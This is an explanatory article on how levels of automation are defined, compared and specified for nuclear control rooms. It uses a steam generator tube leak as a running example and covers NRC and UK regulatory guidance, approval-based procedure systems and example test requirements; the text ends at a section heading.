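A reviewer who knew only the level of automation would miss other differences between diagnostic aids. Two aids that both name generator B as the leaking one could have the same level and function but differ on the other four dimensions. One might apply a simple rule to the radiation readings, while the other combines many measurements in a way the crew cannot follow. One might also rarely miss a leak but often name the wrong generator.

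The function dimension closely follows the operator's four tasks. O'Hara and colleagues called them monitoring and detection, situation assessment, response planning and response implementation.

They added a fifth function, interface management, which covers finding information and arranging it on the screens. During the tube leak, a computer might automatically open the steam line radiation display. This would influence what the operator looked at first, even though the computer had not diagnosed anything or moved a valve.

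### Five levels from an aviation scheme

For the level dimension, O'Hara and colleagues considered Sheridan's work but chose a modified version of a scheme by Charles Billings, who studied aircraft automation at NASA. They said it seemed to fit the variety of automation in nuclear plants best. Billings's scale for pilots ran from direct manual control, through shared control and management by delegation, consent and exception, to autonomous operation. A reviewer can apply its labels to a controller or a sequence of pump starts, whereas Sheridan's list is mainly about choosing among options.

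The nuclear version has five levels. The tube leak examples below illustrate the definitions.

1. *Manual operation.* Operators perform all the tasks. They identify generator B and close its valve.
2. *Shared operation.* Automation performs some parts of a task and operators perform others. A computer identifies B and an operator closes the valve.
3. *Operation by consent.* Automation acts when operators direct it to. They monitor it closely, approve its actions and can intervene with new commands. The computer proposes isolating B and waits for approval.
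4. *Operation by exception.* Automation performs all the tasks unless it meets a defined situation, in which operators must approve critical decisions. The computer isolates the leaking generator by itself, but asks first if two radiation monitors disagree.
5. *Autonomous operation.* Automation performs all the tasks. Operators monitor it and act as a backup if that is necessary, feasible and permitted. The computer isolates the generator in every case.

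The five levels are coarser than Sheridan's ten. The shared operation level covers a computer that lists four valves, one that narrows the list and one that recommends a single valve. The five-level scale has no counterpart to the three upper levels of the ten-level list that differ only in what the computer reports. The guidelines on displays cover reporting. At the top level the operator still monitors the system, whereas at level 10 of the 2000 list the computer ignores the human.

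The definition of consent also covers two arrangements. In one, the operator decides to isolate B and orders the automation to carry out the sequence. In the other, the automation proposes isolating B and the operator approves. Billings's scale would distinguish them because it has a separate level for delegation. The difference matters in a review because an operator who gives the order has already made a diagnosis, while one who approves a proposal may not have.

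O'Hara and colleagues noted that a system can move between levels. A computer-based procedure might normally run at level 3, carrying out a series of steps and then stopping for the operator. The operator might sometimes switch it to level 2 to control each step. An applicant who gives a single level for such a system describes only one of the ways the crew will use it.

### How the NRC uses the levels

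The NRC uses NUREG-0711 to review how an applicant designed the control room and NUREG-0700 to review the result. NUREG-0711 covers twelve parts of a human factors programme, including function allocation, staffing, training and final testing. NUREG-0700 covers the alarms, displays, controls and other equipment that operators will use.

In the first review, the levels are used in function allocation. Under the criterion that Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes quote in *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, applicants should allocate functions to a level of automation and identify the technical basis for each allocation. The basis can be experience with earlier plants, a need for human knowledge and judgement, a need to keep operators involved so that they understand the situation, or a task that demands more speed, repetition or precision than people can manage.

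These reasons resemble the tests that Pulliam and colleagues proposed in 1983, but the applicant now also has to grade the result. For the tube leak, an applicant might choose operation by consent for isolating a generator and argue that a faulty monitor could mislead the computer. The reviewer would then examine that argument. The criterion does not prescribe any particular level.

In the second review, reviewers check whether the equipment supports the division of work that the applicant chose. NUREG-0700, Revision 3 (2020), includes the five-level scale. Its section on automation has guidelines for displays, alerts, control, modes, levels, adaptive automation and operator support systems. The guidelines on levels have separate headings for shared control, operation by consent and operation by exception. Manual and autonomous operation have no headings there, probably because other guidelines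 already cover ordinary controls and the monitoring of automatic systems.

Under one guideline from the 2010 work, a display should accurately represent both the automation and the parts of the plant connected to it. O'Hara and colleagues gave the example of a controller that hides a leak by keeping the tank full, as the pressuriser controller can. Once the level starts to fall, operators have to find out quickly whether the controller or the tank has failed. A reviewer applying this guideline would check that the display shows the crew the flow of added water as well as the tank level.

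The general principles behind the guidelines also suggest asking whether the operator can see the automation's goal, its progress and any problems, and whether the operator can redirect it, stop it or take over. O'Hara and colleagues held that people should generally be in charge of automation, with exceptions such as the reactor trip.

This guidance does not bind applicants as a regulation does. The preface to the NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* states that a review criterion is not a requirement and that the staff may accept a design that departs from it. The levels therefore help the staff organise a review and ask for information, but a design does not pass or fail because of its level of automation.

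The scales also give designers no way to choose among the options. In 2010, O'Hara and colleagues reported that designers had no method for deciding which combinations of level, function and flexibility were appropriate. About a decade later, Higgins and colleagues found a similar gap for adaptive automation. The NRC's guidance was adequate for reviewing how operators monitor such a system and detect its failures, but not for reviewing why an applicant had chosen adaptive automation or which conditions should make the system change the division of work.

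*Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, Revision 4 (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), the current edition, changes the automation section little, if at all. It lists updates to five other sections and a new section on how the control room's equipment works together, along with readability edits throughout.

### A scale for reactors with few or no operators on site

Some developers want to build very small reactors for remote places, where a permanent control room crew would be expensive. In *Achieving a Level of Autonomy for Autonomous Operation of Microreactors*, Agarwal (2023) argued that the design principles in the NRC's automation section implicitly limit innovation for such reactors. He proposed using a six-level scale that he had developed with Alberti and others, partly by adapting the levels for self-driving cars.

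Boring, Ulrich and Lew (2023) summarise the six levels in *Levels of Digitization, Digitalization, and Automation for Advanced Reactors*. At level 0, the operator controls everything by hand. At level 1, operator assistance, the operator sets the state of a component and automation maintains it. At level 2, automation by consent, the operator sets the best condition for a whole system and automation maintains that condition under supervision.

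At level 3, automation by exception, the automation performs operational tasks in limited areas, while the operator approves them and is ready to take over. At level 4, it covers a broader range of operations with some reliance on the operator. At level 5, it handles every area of operation, and an operator supervises from a distance.

At the upper levels of Alberti and colleagues' scale, a system ranks higher if it can handle a wider range of conditions, which the NRC's definitions do not measure. For example, suppose one system can isolate a leaking generator only at full power, and another can also do so during startup. Both could be autonomous on the NRC scale, but the second would be more likely to qualify for a high level on Alberti and colleagues' scale.

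Agarwal's complaint is only partly about the levels, since the NRC scale already has an autonomous level that a developer can use to describe a highly automatic reactor. The principle that people should generally be in charge and able to take over is a stronger constraint, and it is harder to satisfy when the nearest operator is far away. A new scale can describe remote supervision more precisely, but the developer would still have to show that remote supervision is safe.

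### A scale for computer-based procedures

Developers of small modular reactors plan to run several reactors from one control room with a small crew. Choi and Kim (2026), in *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors*, give the example of NuScale, whose design has NRC approval for three operators to control up to twelve reactors. The crew would do much of its work through computer-based procedures, and Choi and Kim consider the existing scales too coarse to specify these procedures.

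One adaptation divides the work of a procedure system into providing information, supporting decisions and carrying out actions, and defines six levels that combine these functions. At level 1, the screen shows the text of a paper procedure. Level 2 adds plant readings and marks the current step. At level 3, the system evaluates conditions and recommends which branch of the procedure to follow, but the operator still performs every control action. At level 4, the system carries out actions after the operator explicitly approves them. At level 5, it carries them out unless the operator rejects them in time, and at level 6, it selects and runs whole procedures by itself.

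This scale separates designs that the NRC groups together under shared operation. In the tube leak, a procedure that displays the four radiation readings is at level 2, while one that evaluates them and recommends the steps for isolating B is at level 3. The crew could make quite different mistakes with each procedure.

Choi and Kim also listed 22 functions of a procedure system and the levels at which each becomes available. Operators can see their colleagues' progress at level 2 and above, but they share the full state of a procedure in real time only at level 3 and above. Choi and Kim considered real-time sharing nearly essential where one crew runs several reactors. The list is more useful to a software designer than a level alone, but they based it on a review of literature and existing guidance and did not test it with operators.

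### Idaho's work on separating and combining dimensions

Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman (2015) of Idaho National Laboratory adopted the five levels in *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration* because O'Hara and Higgins had tailored them to the nuclear industry. The researchers initially kept the NRC dimensions of level, function and flexibility separate, but combined them into one after two experiments with a simplified process simulation.

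Oxstrand and colleagues found that they could not separate the effects of the three on people, because the three overlapped so much in a working system. Automating more of the work usually meant automating more kinds of work too. They also argued that only the fully manual and fully automatic ends of the scale are fixed, because the levels between them involve some change in who does what.

Their result is a good reason to interpret experiments carefully, but it does not show that a designer should merge the dimensions. The participants had no experience of nuclear operations, and the simulated process was much simpler than a plant. Level and function can also vary separately, as the diagnostic aid and the push-button isolation sequence show.

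Boring and colleagues instead separated the type of task from who or what performs it. Their scheme, ARUGULA, is a grid with four rows for detecting, understanding, deciding and acting, and three columns for whether a person, a machine or both perform the task. A designer can record that a person and a machine diagnose a tube leak together while the machine closes the valves. However, "shared" covers any split of the work, so the grid does not show whether the operator has to approve an action or only has a chance to stop it.

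They also warned that a more digital control room is not necessarily more automated. *Digitization* turns analogue information into digital form, as when a screen replaces a gauge. *Digitalization* adds something new, such as a trend graph. *Automation* gives work to a machine. Boring, Ulrich and Mortenson (2019) had already distinguished automation that controls the plant from automation that gathers and combines information, and both kinds can appear on the same screen.

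The distinction exposes a weakness in Choi and Kim's scale, which has no obvious place for a procedure with a built-in button and no automation behind it. An operator who presses a button on a procedure screen to control the valve on B does the same work as one who turns a switch on a panel, so Boring and colleagues count the button mainly as digitization. Choi and Kim make such built-in controls available only from level 4, where the system carries out approved actions.

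### EPRI's rating

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry, wanted to survey automation across whole plants, including maintenance and office work. For *Landscape of Automation in Nuclear Power Plants* (2022), it used a ten-level scale by David Kaber and Mica Endsley. The scale assigns each of four roles (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it) to a person, a computer or both.

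EPRI cautioned that a higher score does not necessarily mean that a system is closer to full automation. Each level is a combination of human and computer roles, and only some steps between levels add automation in every role. In the table of roles, the person and computer share the selection of an option at level 6, but at level 7 the computer alone generates the options and the person makes the selection. Similarly, the computer implements the action at level 3 but shares that role with the person at level 4.

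EPRI's examples also show how much information a single score can lose. EPRI rated sensors that continuously check the turbine's lubricating oil at level 2, because people still decide what to do about a bad reading. It gave the same rating to camera systems that look for overheating equipment or steam leaks, although these need much more manual help. The oil sensors don't match level 2 closely either, because at that level the computer helps carry out the action, while in EPRI's example people do all of that work.

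### Where the scales disagree

The table compares the scales by what the operator and the computer do, since the names of the levels don't reliably indicate this. Several placements are approximate because the definitions can be read in more than one way.

| Arrangement | Ten-level list (2000 version) | NRC scale | Alberti scale | Choi–Kim procedure scale | Kaber–Endsley scale | Main disagreement |
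|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator identifies B and closes the valve. | 1 | 1, manual | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| The computer recommends B and the operator closes the valve. | 4 | 2, shared | No clear place | 3 | About 4 | The Alberti definitions do not mention advice. |
| A controller holds the water level that the operator set. | 7 to 9 | 2 or 5, depending on how widely one defines the task | 1 or 2 | Outside its scope | 9 or 10 | The same controller is near the top of one scale and near the bottom of another. |
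| The computer proposes B and closes the valve after approval. | 5 | 3, consent | Nearest to 3, exception | 4, consent | About 6 | The Alberti scale uses "consent" for something else. |
| The computer closes the valve unless the operator objects in time. | 6 | Nearest to 4, exception | No clear place | 5, exception | No separate level for a veto | Only two of the scales define a timed veto. |
| The computer closes the valve by itself, but asks first in defined situations. | No single level | 4, exception | Nearest to 3, exception | No single level | No single level | The NRC and procedure scales use "exception" differently. |
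| The computer isolates the generator while the operator monitors. | 7 to 9 | 5, autonomous | 4 or 5 | 6 | 9 | The scales differ on how far the operator remains a backup. |

The pressuriser controller, in the third row, ranks high on the ten-level list because it chooses and makes each adjustment without approval. It ranks low on the Alberti scale because a person chose its target. Both descriptions are accurate, but an engineer who converted one number to the other by counting up from the bottom would get a badly wrong answer.

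"Consent" is also ambiguous. On the NRC scale, operators direct the automation and approve its actions, but on the Alberti scale an operator can set a system's condition once and the automation may then make hundreds of adjustments without further approval. An applicant who promised "automation by consent" could mean either.

The disagreement over "exception" could affect safety more directly. Choi and Kim wrote that their levels correspond approximately to the NRC's and that designers could adopt them without redefining regulatory terms. But at their level 5, the automation closes the valve if the operator does not respond before the time limit. At the NRC's level 4, the automation must wait for approval if the design treats isolating a generator as a critical decision when the monitors disagree. If the operator is busy with another alarm and does not respond, the valve would therefore close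 at Choi and Kim's level 5 but stay open at the NRC's level 4.

The most important boundary also falls at different points on the scales. Choi and Kim put it where the computer first carries out approved actions and the operator changes from controller to approver. Boring and colleagues split the Alberti scale between levels 2 and 3, calling the lower levels supported and the higher ones automated. Choi and Kim report that Alberti and colleagues themselves put the turning point between levels 3 and 4, after automation by exception. A rule that allowed only designs "below the tipping point" would therefore permit very different control rooms depending on the scale its author had in mind.

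### The United Kingdom's approach

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers whether relying on people or equipment is justified. Its assessment principle EKP.5 ranks safety measures by preference. Passive measures, which need no active equipment or human action, come first. Administrative measures, such as an instruction to an operator, are for cases where an engineered control is impossible or not reasonably practicable.

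Under ONR's guidance on procedures, a company that relies on an administrative measure must explain why it could not reasonably use a kind of protection ranked higher in EKP.5. It must also show that people can do what the safety case claims, with stronger evidence for larger claimed reductions in risk. EKP.5 ranks kinds of protection but does not grade how an operator and a computer share a decision.

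ONR's *Allocation of Function Between Human and Engineered Systems* (2023) gives inspectors guidance on an allocation process consistent with BS EN 61839:2014, a standard for assigning functions in control room design. The 2023 edition also extended ONR's guiding principles on automation.

The two countries' criteria would require somewhat different arguments for leaving the valve closure in the tube leak to the crew. Under the NRC criterion in NUREG-0711, which allows any level of automation that the applicant can justify, the applicant would assign the closure to manual or shared operation and give a technical basis. Under the UK's EKP.5, which starts from a preference for engineered protection, the company would have to explain why it could not reasonably provide an engineered measure, and then support its claim that the crew would close the right valve in time.

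New designs have made the subject more pressing in Britain too. ONR examines reactor designs through Generic Design Assessment before construction at a particular site. In a research order, *Provision of Human Factors Guidance in the Area of Substantiation*, ONR said it needed to understand better how advanced interfaces would affect operators. It cited the digital control systems in designs undergoing that assessment, and gave high automation levels and digital procedures as examples of the technology.

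## How does automation that proposes and waits for approval work in a control room?

Operation by consent is easiest to follow in a computer-based procedure, because the written procedure already divides the work into steps. With a paper procedure, an operator reads a step, looks up the plant readings it mentions, decides whether its condition holds, and then goes to the controls. *Computerized procedure system for the APR1400 simulator* (Hong, Lee and Hwang, 2009) lists the lack of interaction with surrounding digital systems among the limitations of paper procedures.

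*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020) reproduces a list of fifteen procedure functions from a 2000 NRC study, including checking whether a procedure applies, resolving the logic of a step, choosing the next step and controlling equipment. Each function can separately be manual, advisory, shared or automatic. In operation by consent, the computer may do nearly all of them, but it can't operate equipment until a person approves.

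### One cycle of operation by consent

Suppose the crew is following the procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube and has reached the step that isolates the damaged generator. The approval step below is modeled on Choi and Kim's description, in which the operator presses a button such as "Execute" before the computer acts. The plant details are illustrative.

1. *Read.* The computer collects the radiation readings from the four steam lines and the water levels in the four generators.
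2. *Evaluate.* The step applies to a generator with high radiation on its steam line and a water level that the feedwater flow does not explain. The computer tests this condition and finds that only B meets it.
3. *Propose.* The screen displays "Isolate generator B" and lists the commands that would follow: stop main feedwater to B, close its main steam isolation valve, and close its drain and blowdown valves.
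4. *Show the grounds.* Next to the proposal, the screen displays the condition, the readings and any measurement that does not fit.
5. *Wait.* The computer sends no command until the operator presses "Execute". Meanwhile, it keeps reading the plant data.
6. *Act.* After the approval, the computer sends the listed commands in order.
7. *Confirm.* The computer checks the position sensors to see whether the valves have closed, and the steam flow from B to see whether the plant has responded. If a valve has stuck, the computer stops and alerts the operator.
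8. *Stop.* At the next hold point the computer waits again. The operator checks the result and decides whether to release the next group of steps.

The plant keeps changing while a proposal waits for approval. If the operator presses "Execute" after four minutes, the readings that led to the proposal are four minutes old. The computer therefore has to test the condition again just before it acts, and withdraw the proposal if the condition no longer holds.

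A similar problem can arise after the crew completes a step, because some instructions in emergency procedures stay in force and the crew may have to carry them out again. Kim and Lee addressed this problem for the APR1400, a Korean pressurised water reactor, in *Monitoring Re-execution Condition of Continuous Action Step in Computerized Procedure System*.

### The same cycle with a veto window

In Choi and Kim's version of operation by exception, the computer still reads, evaluates, proposes and shows its reasons, but it waits only a limited time for the operator. If the operator has not rejected the commands by then, the computer sends them.

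Operators set the pace under management by consent, so they can take as long as they need to compare the radiation readings. Under management by exception, the computer may announce the next action while the operator is still checking the last one. A designer can reduce this time pressure by delaying each announcement until the computer has confirmed the previous result, or by adding a button that stops the countdown.

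The designer also has to decide when the countdown starts. If it starts when the computer issues the message, an operator who is looking at another screen may lose most of the time available to respond. The problem is worse when one crew runs several reactors, because two countdowns can run at once.

The design also needs to define what a rejection cancels. Suppose the operator rejects the command to close the steam valve on steam generator B because the radiation monitor looks faulty. If the rejection cancels only that command, the computer may still stop the feedwater to B and leave the generator half isolated. If it cancels the whole sequence, the crew has to work out which commands have already gone through. Canceling the sequence is probably better here, since all the commands depend on the same diagnosis.

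### From controller to approver

Choi and Kim defined six levels of automation that show where approval enters a procedure system. They graded information, decision support and action separately on four-value scales, then chose six of the 64 possible combinations as levels.

| Level | Information | Decision support | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Digitised paper procedure | Text display only | None | Manual |
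| 2. Cognitive aid | Live plant data | Alerts | Manual |
| 3. Decision aid | Live plant data | Recommendation | Manual |
| 4. Automation by consent | Diagnosis | Recommendation | After approval |
| 5. Automation by exception | Diagnosis | Recommendation | Unless vetoed |
| 6. Autonomous execution | Diagnosis | Inside the system | Without approval |

The main change comes between levels 3 and 4, where the operator goes from controlling the plant to approving the automation's proposals. Choi and Kim expect designs at level 4 and above to need more human factors testing, because the operator must now also monitor the automation and take over from it, which may increase workload.

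The framework leaves out some reasonable designs. It has no level for a computer that diagnoses the leak and recommends isolating B but leaves the valves to the crew, because diagnosis first appears together with automatic action. The boundary is also less sharp in the written descriptions than in the table. Level 3 is supposed to offer only live data, but Choi and Kim's example of it is a computer that automatically diagnoses whether the crew should enter an emergency procedure.

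Choi and Kim acknowledged that they identified only one such turning point and that their guidance does not cover systems that change level during operation. They plan to test the framework with operators in a simulator.

### Designs for real reactors

NuScale's design for a small modular reactor clearly uses operator consent in two places. O'Hara and Higgins describe the design as it stood in 2016, before the company had finished it. One use is in the start-up, which consists of several automated sequences. Each sequence ends at a checkpoint, where the operators verify that it ran correctly and that the start-up is progressing normally before they start the next one.

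The other use concerns boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps control the chain reaction when dissolved in the reactor water. The automation monitors the boron concentration, alerts the operator if it needs to change, and recommends an action. The operator can accept, modify or reject the recommendation. Modifying it is useful when an operator agrees that the water needs more boron but wants to add less than recommended at first.

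O'Hara and Higgins classed both arrangements as operation by consent, although the operator gives an order at each checkpoint during the start-up and responds to a proposal in boron control.

A control system in the advanced boiling water reactor (ABWR) automates normal start-up, shutdown and changes of power, according to GE-Hitachi's *ABWR Design Control Document Tier 2* (2019). In automatic mode, it sends commands and target values to the controllers of individual plant systems, but it cannot directly change a safety-related system. When a sequence requires such a change, the control system prompts the operator, who makes the change by hand on separate controls.

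The ABWR's automatic start-up cannot continue past a change to a safety system until the crew makes that change. This is stricter than operation by consent, in which the operator approves an action and the automation carries it out. For the automated parts of the sequence, GE-Hitachi emphasises that the operator can stop the automation at any time, which is closer to a veto than to a series of approvals.

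The ABWR also has a semi-automatic mode, in which the computer prompts the operator with the next step and monitors the plant's progress but performs no control actions. GE-Hitachi left applicants for a licence to build the plant to determine how the automation would affect operators' reliability and what would happen if the control system malfunctioned.

The APR1400's procedure system seems to stop earlier in the cycle. *Progress of Design Improvements for APR1400 Computerized Procedure System* (Lee and Seong, 2015) lists its application to eight reactors, four at Shin-Kori and Shin-Hanul in South Korea and four at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates. Kim and Lee describe computerised emergency procedures that support monitoring, decision-making and access to controls. *Computerized Procedure Using the Hierarchical State Machine and the Active Object* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2010) classes the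 system as operator support. These descriptions suggest that the computer helps the operator reach the right control but leaves the operator to issue the command.

### How much one approval covers

One approval can cover a single command or a block of steps. Choi and Kim require an approval for each block at level 4 but do not say how long a block should be. In the tube leak, the designer could require approval before each valve closes or once for the whole isolation of B.

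Separate approvals let the operator see the result of one command before allowing the next. They also take longer and interrupt other work, and the later ones may add little. For example, if the operator has already accepted that B is leaking, a second request to approve closing its blowdown valve gives them nothing new to decide.

Approving a longer block of steps at once saves time, but the operator approves the later steps using only the information available at the start. It is therefore sensible to end a block just before a step that depends on a result not yet known. Stopping main feedwater to steam generator B and closing its valves both follow from one diagnosis, so they can share an approval. The next part of the procedure might redirect auxiliary feedwater to the other three generators, but that decision needs a separate approval because it depends on their water levels after the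 isolation.

The level of automation can change as operators work. The French power company Électricité de France built FITNESS, a prototype control room that ran on a plant simulator. O'Hara and Higgins report that its designers considered fixed levels of automation a problem because the demands on operators vary. They let operators choose during operation whether to run procedure steps manually or automatically. Nobody has published a test of whether this helped.

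A block usually ends at a hold point. NuScale puts hold points at the end of each start-up sequence, when the operators have results to check. The ABWR depends on the operator when there are changes to safety systems. Hold points also fit naturally before an action that is hard to undo, and wherever the computer lacks information, for example because a worker has to look at a valve that has no position sensor.

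The plant must also stay safe at a hold point while the crew thinks. It could be worse to pause than to continue if the computer has stopped one supply of water and not yet started another.

### What the approver needs to see

An operator can check a proposal only against the information available. O'Hara and colleagues wanted displays to show an automatic system's goal, progress and reasoning, and how responsibilities are divided between the system and the crew. For the tube leak, the screen would show that the goal is to isolate B, which readings support that goal, which commands the system has sent and which tasks remain with the crew.

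Too much detail would slow the operator down, so NuScale's design divides the information among several displays. A "workbench" display shows at a glance which automated sequences are active and how far each has progressed, and operators can open a more detailed page for complex automation. *Computerized Procedure Interface for Nuclear Power Plant* (Jung, 2017) lays out the procedure itself as a flowchart, which shows the order of the steps, alongside a logic tree, which shows how conditions combine. Operators who can see both can check why the computer chose a branch and where that branch leads.

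The source of the evidence matters as much as its layout. If a faulty monitor on generator A causes the computer to make a wrong proposal, a display that shows only that monitor's reading will make the proposal look sound. The operator needs at least one measurement that does not depend on that monitor, such as the water level in each generator.

When one crew runs several reactors, the display must also clearly show which reactor a proposal is for, because an operator could approve the right action for the wrong reactor. NuScale planned to have the automation select the correct reactor's procedure when an alarm sounds, partly to prevent such errors.

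O'Hara and colleagues also recommended giving operators information about how reliable the automation is in different situations, so that they know when to watch it more closely. This is straightforward for a simple controller, but they acknowledged that it is hard to say how to measure or display the reliability of a computer that diagnoses leaks.

### Silence, faults and the return of control

Under operation by consent, the equipment stays as it is if nobody responds to a proposal. The designer still has to decide what the computer does in the meantime, such as repeating the alert, raising its priority or notifying the supervisor. O'Hara and colleagues advised grading messages by importance to keep them from intruding too much, which suggests that a proposal to isolate a leaking generator should be harder to miss than one to adjust the boron slightly.

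Repeated alerts do not help if the whole crew is busy. If delaying the action for a few minutes would be dangerous, the plant needs separate automatic protection, or the designer should not make the action depend on approval.

In the ABWR, the operator can also take back control at any point in an automatic sequence by selecting manual mode. The control system returns to manual mode by itself after a reactor trip, a turbine trip or certain equipment failures. The logic in the individual plant systems then directs the automatic response, and the operator can restart the automatic sequence later if conditions permit.

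"Manual" therefore means that the system coordinating the sequence has stopped while many other controllers keep working. The change often follows a major disturbance, so the crew has to work out what they now control and what is still automatic when they are already busy.

Misunderstanding what automation is controlling can be dangerous. O'Hara and Higgins cite the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco, which killed three passengers. The pilots believed the automatic throttle was controlling their airspeed, but it was in "hold" mode, so neither the throttle nor the pilots were controlling airspeed. In a control room, a crew could similarly assume an interrupted procedure was still feeding water to the undamaged generators. When the crew takes over, it needs a list of the commands that have succeeded, those that have not, and the controllers that are still running.

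Operators should also be able to see a failure at once. NuScale's display puts a red box around the icon of a failed sequence. O'Hara and colleagues recommended that automation also warn operators when conditions are making it unreliable, so they can become more involved before it stops.

### When approval becomes a formality

Approval protects the plant only if the operator would notice a bad proposal, and the fewer mistakes the computer makes, the less practice the operator gets at noticing them. If one proposal in 500 were wrong and an operator received ten in a shift, the operator would see a wrong one every fifty shifts on average. For the other proposals, a careful check would take time and find nothing, and pressing "Execute" straight away would work just as well.

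O'Hara and Higgins list such complacency among the known problems of highly automated systems. Approving a proposal is also easier than rejecting it, because an operator who rejects it has to find another course of action. Eventually the operator may approve proposals out of habit. The recorded approvals can then make the design appear to have two independent checks when it has only one.

Several features of the designs above could help. Operators are less likely to approve by reflex when there are fewer approvals and each covers a real decision. At a NuScale checkpoint, operators must verify what has already happened, which is a more definite task than agreeing to a plan. Operators who can modify a boron recommendation may consider the amount as well as the direction. NuScale also planned for operators to perform automated tasks by hand periodically, so they would keep the skill to judge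 the computer's work and take over from it.

A designer could also ask the operator to name the leaking generator before the computer shows its answer. The two diagnoses would then be more independent, though the delay might be unacceptable in a fast event.

The evidence for such measures is weaker than the guidance might suggest. O'Hara and colleagues noted that many of the studies behind their guidelines used students doing fairly simple tasks on desktop computers. Licensed operators have more training and more at stake, which might make them more careful. They also work with the same automation for years, which gives them more time to form habits.

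Automation that waits for approval is safer if some limits hold whether or not the approver is paying attention. For example, at low power the ABWR's rod control system blocks any control rod movement that departs from a pre-established sequence. Above that power range, another function enforces the fuel's heat limits when the plant is in automatic operation. *ABWR Design Control Document Tier 1* specifies both functions, which keep a careless approval from causing certain kinds of harm.

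### Actions that start without approval

O'Hara and colleagues gave two reasons for letting automation start some actions, such as a reactor trip, without consent. People cannot reliably perform some actions as quickly or precisely as the plant requires, and automation may have to start a critical action that people have failed to start.

A trip in the ABWR leaves little time for approval. After a trip signal, water under high pressure drives the control rods into the core, and on average they must be fully inserted within 2.80 seconds. The electric motors that position the rods in normal operation may take up to 135 seconds to move them the same distance. If an operator needed ten seconds to read and approve a proposed trip, full insertion would take more than four times as long.

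The ABWR trip also works when a signal is lost. Compressed air holds shut the valves that release the high-pressure water. A trip signal cuts the electrical power to a smaller valve, which then lets the air escape, allowing springs to open the main valves. Losing electrical power or air pressure also opens them. In operation by consent, the equipment stays as it is if the operator doesn't respond, whereas here the loss of a signal shuts the reactor down.

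The difference makes sense because the two mistakes have different consequences. An unnecessary trip interrupts electricity production and gives the crew extra work, but it still stops the chain reaction, whereas isolating the wrong steam generator lets the leak continue.

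## How is a level chosen and written into a specification?

A designer who wants operation by consent for the tube leak must still tell a software team what to build and a test team what to check. A level number or name is too vague for either team. For example, ONR's *Human Machine Interface (HMI)* (2025) repeats the NRC's five levels for British inspectors, but its entry for operation by exception gives two different descriptions. In one, people must approve critical actions before they start. In the other, the system starts most actions unless the operator intervenes. A supplier could build either and claim to have met the requirement.

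The example specification here therefore describes what the computer and the operator do. Its numbers are all invented, and it covers the same plant with four steam generators and a leak in generator B.

### From the function to the levels

ONR divides function allocation into four steps: identify the functions, set allocation criteria, allocate the functions, then verify and validate the result. It wants the criteria set before allocation starts, because a team that writes them afterwards can choose criteria that favour its existing design.

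For the tube leak, the function is to stop radioactive water escaping through the damaged steam generator while keeping the others available for cooling. "Close the steam valve on B" would be a poor statement of the function because it assumes the diagnosis has already been made and leaves out the cooling. The team splits the function into the four stages and gives each a provisional level.

| Stage | Computer | Operator | Reason |
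|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collects radiation, water level and feedwater readings and keeps a history of alarms | Can open any original reading | The work is continuous and repetitive. |
| Analysing it | Names the generator it considers to be leaking | Checks the diagnosis against an independent measurement | A faulty monitor could mislead the computer. |
| Selecting an action | Proposes isolating that generator | Approves or rejects the proposal | A wrong choice disables an undamaged generator. |
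| Carrying it out | Stops the feedwater and closes the valves after approval | Can stop the sequence | The commands are routine once the diagnosis is right. |

The team would then revise these levels using the human and reliability criteria of the 2000 design procedure.

ONR's example levels distinguish sequences that an operator starts after noticing the need from those that the technology recommends. The NRC's definition of consent covers both. The tube-leak design falls under recommended sequences, but ONR's entry for those includes both an operator who permits the action and one who carries it out, so the specification has to state which role the operator has.

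### Requirements that a design can fail

The requirement "The system shall isolate a leaking generator with appropriate operator oversight" is useless because no test could show that a design had failed it. A useful requirement needs more detail, as a real tube rupture shows.

On 14 March 1993 a tube ruptured in one of the two steam generators at Palo Verde Unit 2 in Arizona. According to NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-56* (1993), the operators suspected a rupture early, partly because a radiation monitor on that generator's steam line was in alarm. About ten minutes after the rupture they tripped the reactor, and the alarm cleared soon afterwards because the monitor had been responding to a short-lived form of nitrogen, which the reactor produces much less of after a trip. Meanwhile an automatic isolation signal had cut off the monitors on the blowdown lines. The monitor on the condenser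 exhaust had an unsuitable alarm point and was also reading too low.

The operators went through the diagnostic procedure twice, found no radiation alarm at the step that checks for one, and did not identify the tube rupture. There was still no alarm when they later reached a similar check in another procedure. Two monitors went into alarm about five minutes after that, but the rules did not allow the crew to repeat the step. The crew isolated the steam generator 2 hours and 53 minutes after the rupture.

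No computer was proposing actions at Palo Verde, but one running the same logic would have made the same mistake. The safeguard of retesting a condition just before acting could have made things worse. If the computer had correctly proposed isolating the generator before the trip, the cleared alarm could have led it to withdraw the proposal. The specification therefore has to define how the computer treats evidence that has disappeared.

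| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| 1. The computer shall keep using a radiation alarm in its diagnosis for 60 minutes after the alarm clears, unless an operator marks it as false. | Simulate a leak whose alarm clears after the trip. The computer must still name B. |
| 2. Within 2 minutes of two independent measurements indicating the same generator, the screen shall name it and show the readings for and against, any failed sensor and the proposed commands. | Simulate a leak in each generator, at full and low power, with and without a faulty monitor. |
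| 3. The computer shall send no isolation command until an operator approves the named generator. It shall repeat an unanswered alert every 2 minutes. | Leave a proposal unanswered for 30 minutes. No valve may move. |
| 4. If the operator rejects the proposal or stops the sequence, the computer shall cancel all remaining commands and list those it has already sent. | Reject the proposal, then repeat the test and stop the sequence after each command. |
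| 5. If a valve does not close within 15 seconds of a command, the computer shall stop and identify the valve. | Hold each valve open in turn. |
| 6. If the computer fails, a separate monitor shall raise an alarm within 5 seconds, and the computer shall send no further commands. | Cut its power, then freeze its software, at every point in the sequence. |
| 7. The operator shall be able to take manual control of every isolation valve at any time, using controls that do not depend on the computer. | Take over at every point, with the computer working and with it failed. |

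The sixth requirement specifies a separate monitor because a failed computer may be unable to report its own failure. The seventh does not guarantee that the crew will use the independent controls. ONR warns that people may be reluctant to leave a screen-based system for its hard-wired backup, even with evidence that the screen is showing bad data. The crew therefore also has to practise switching to the hard-wired controls.

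### The time test

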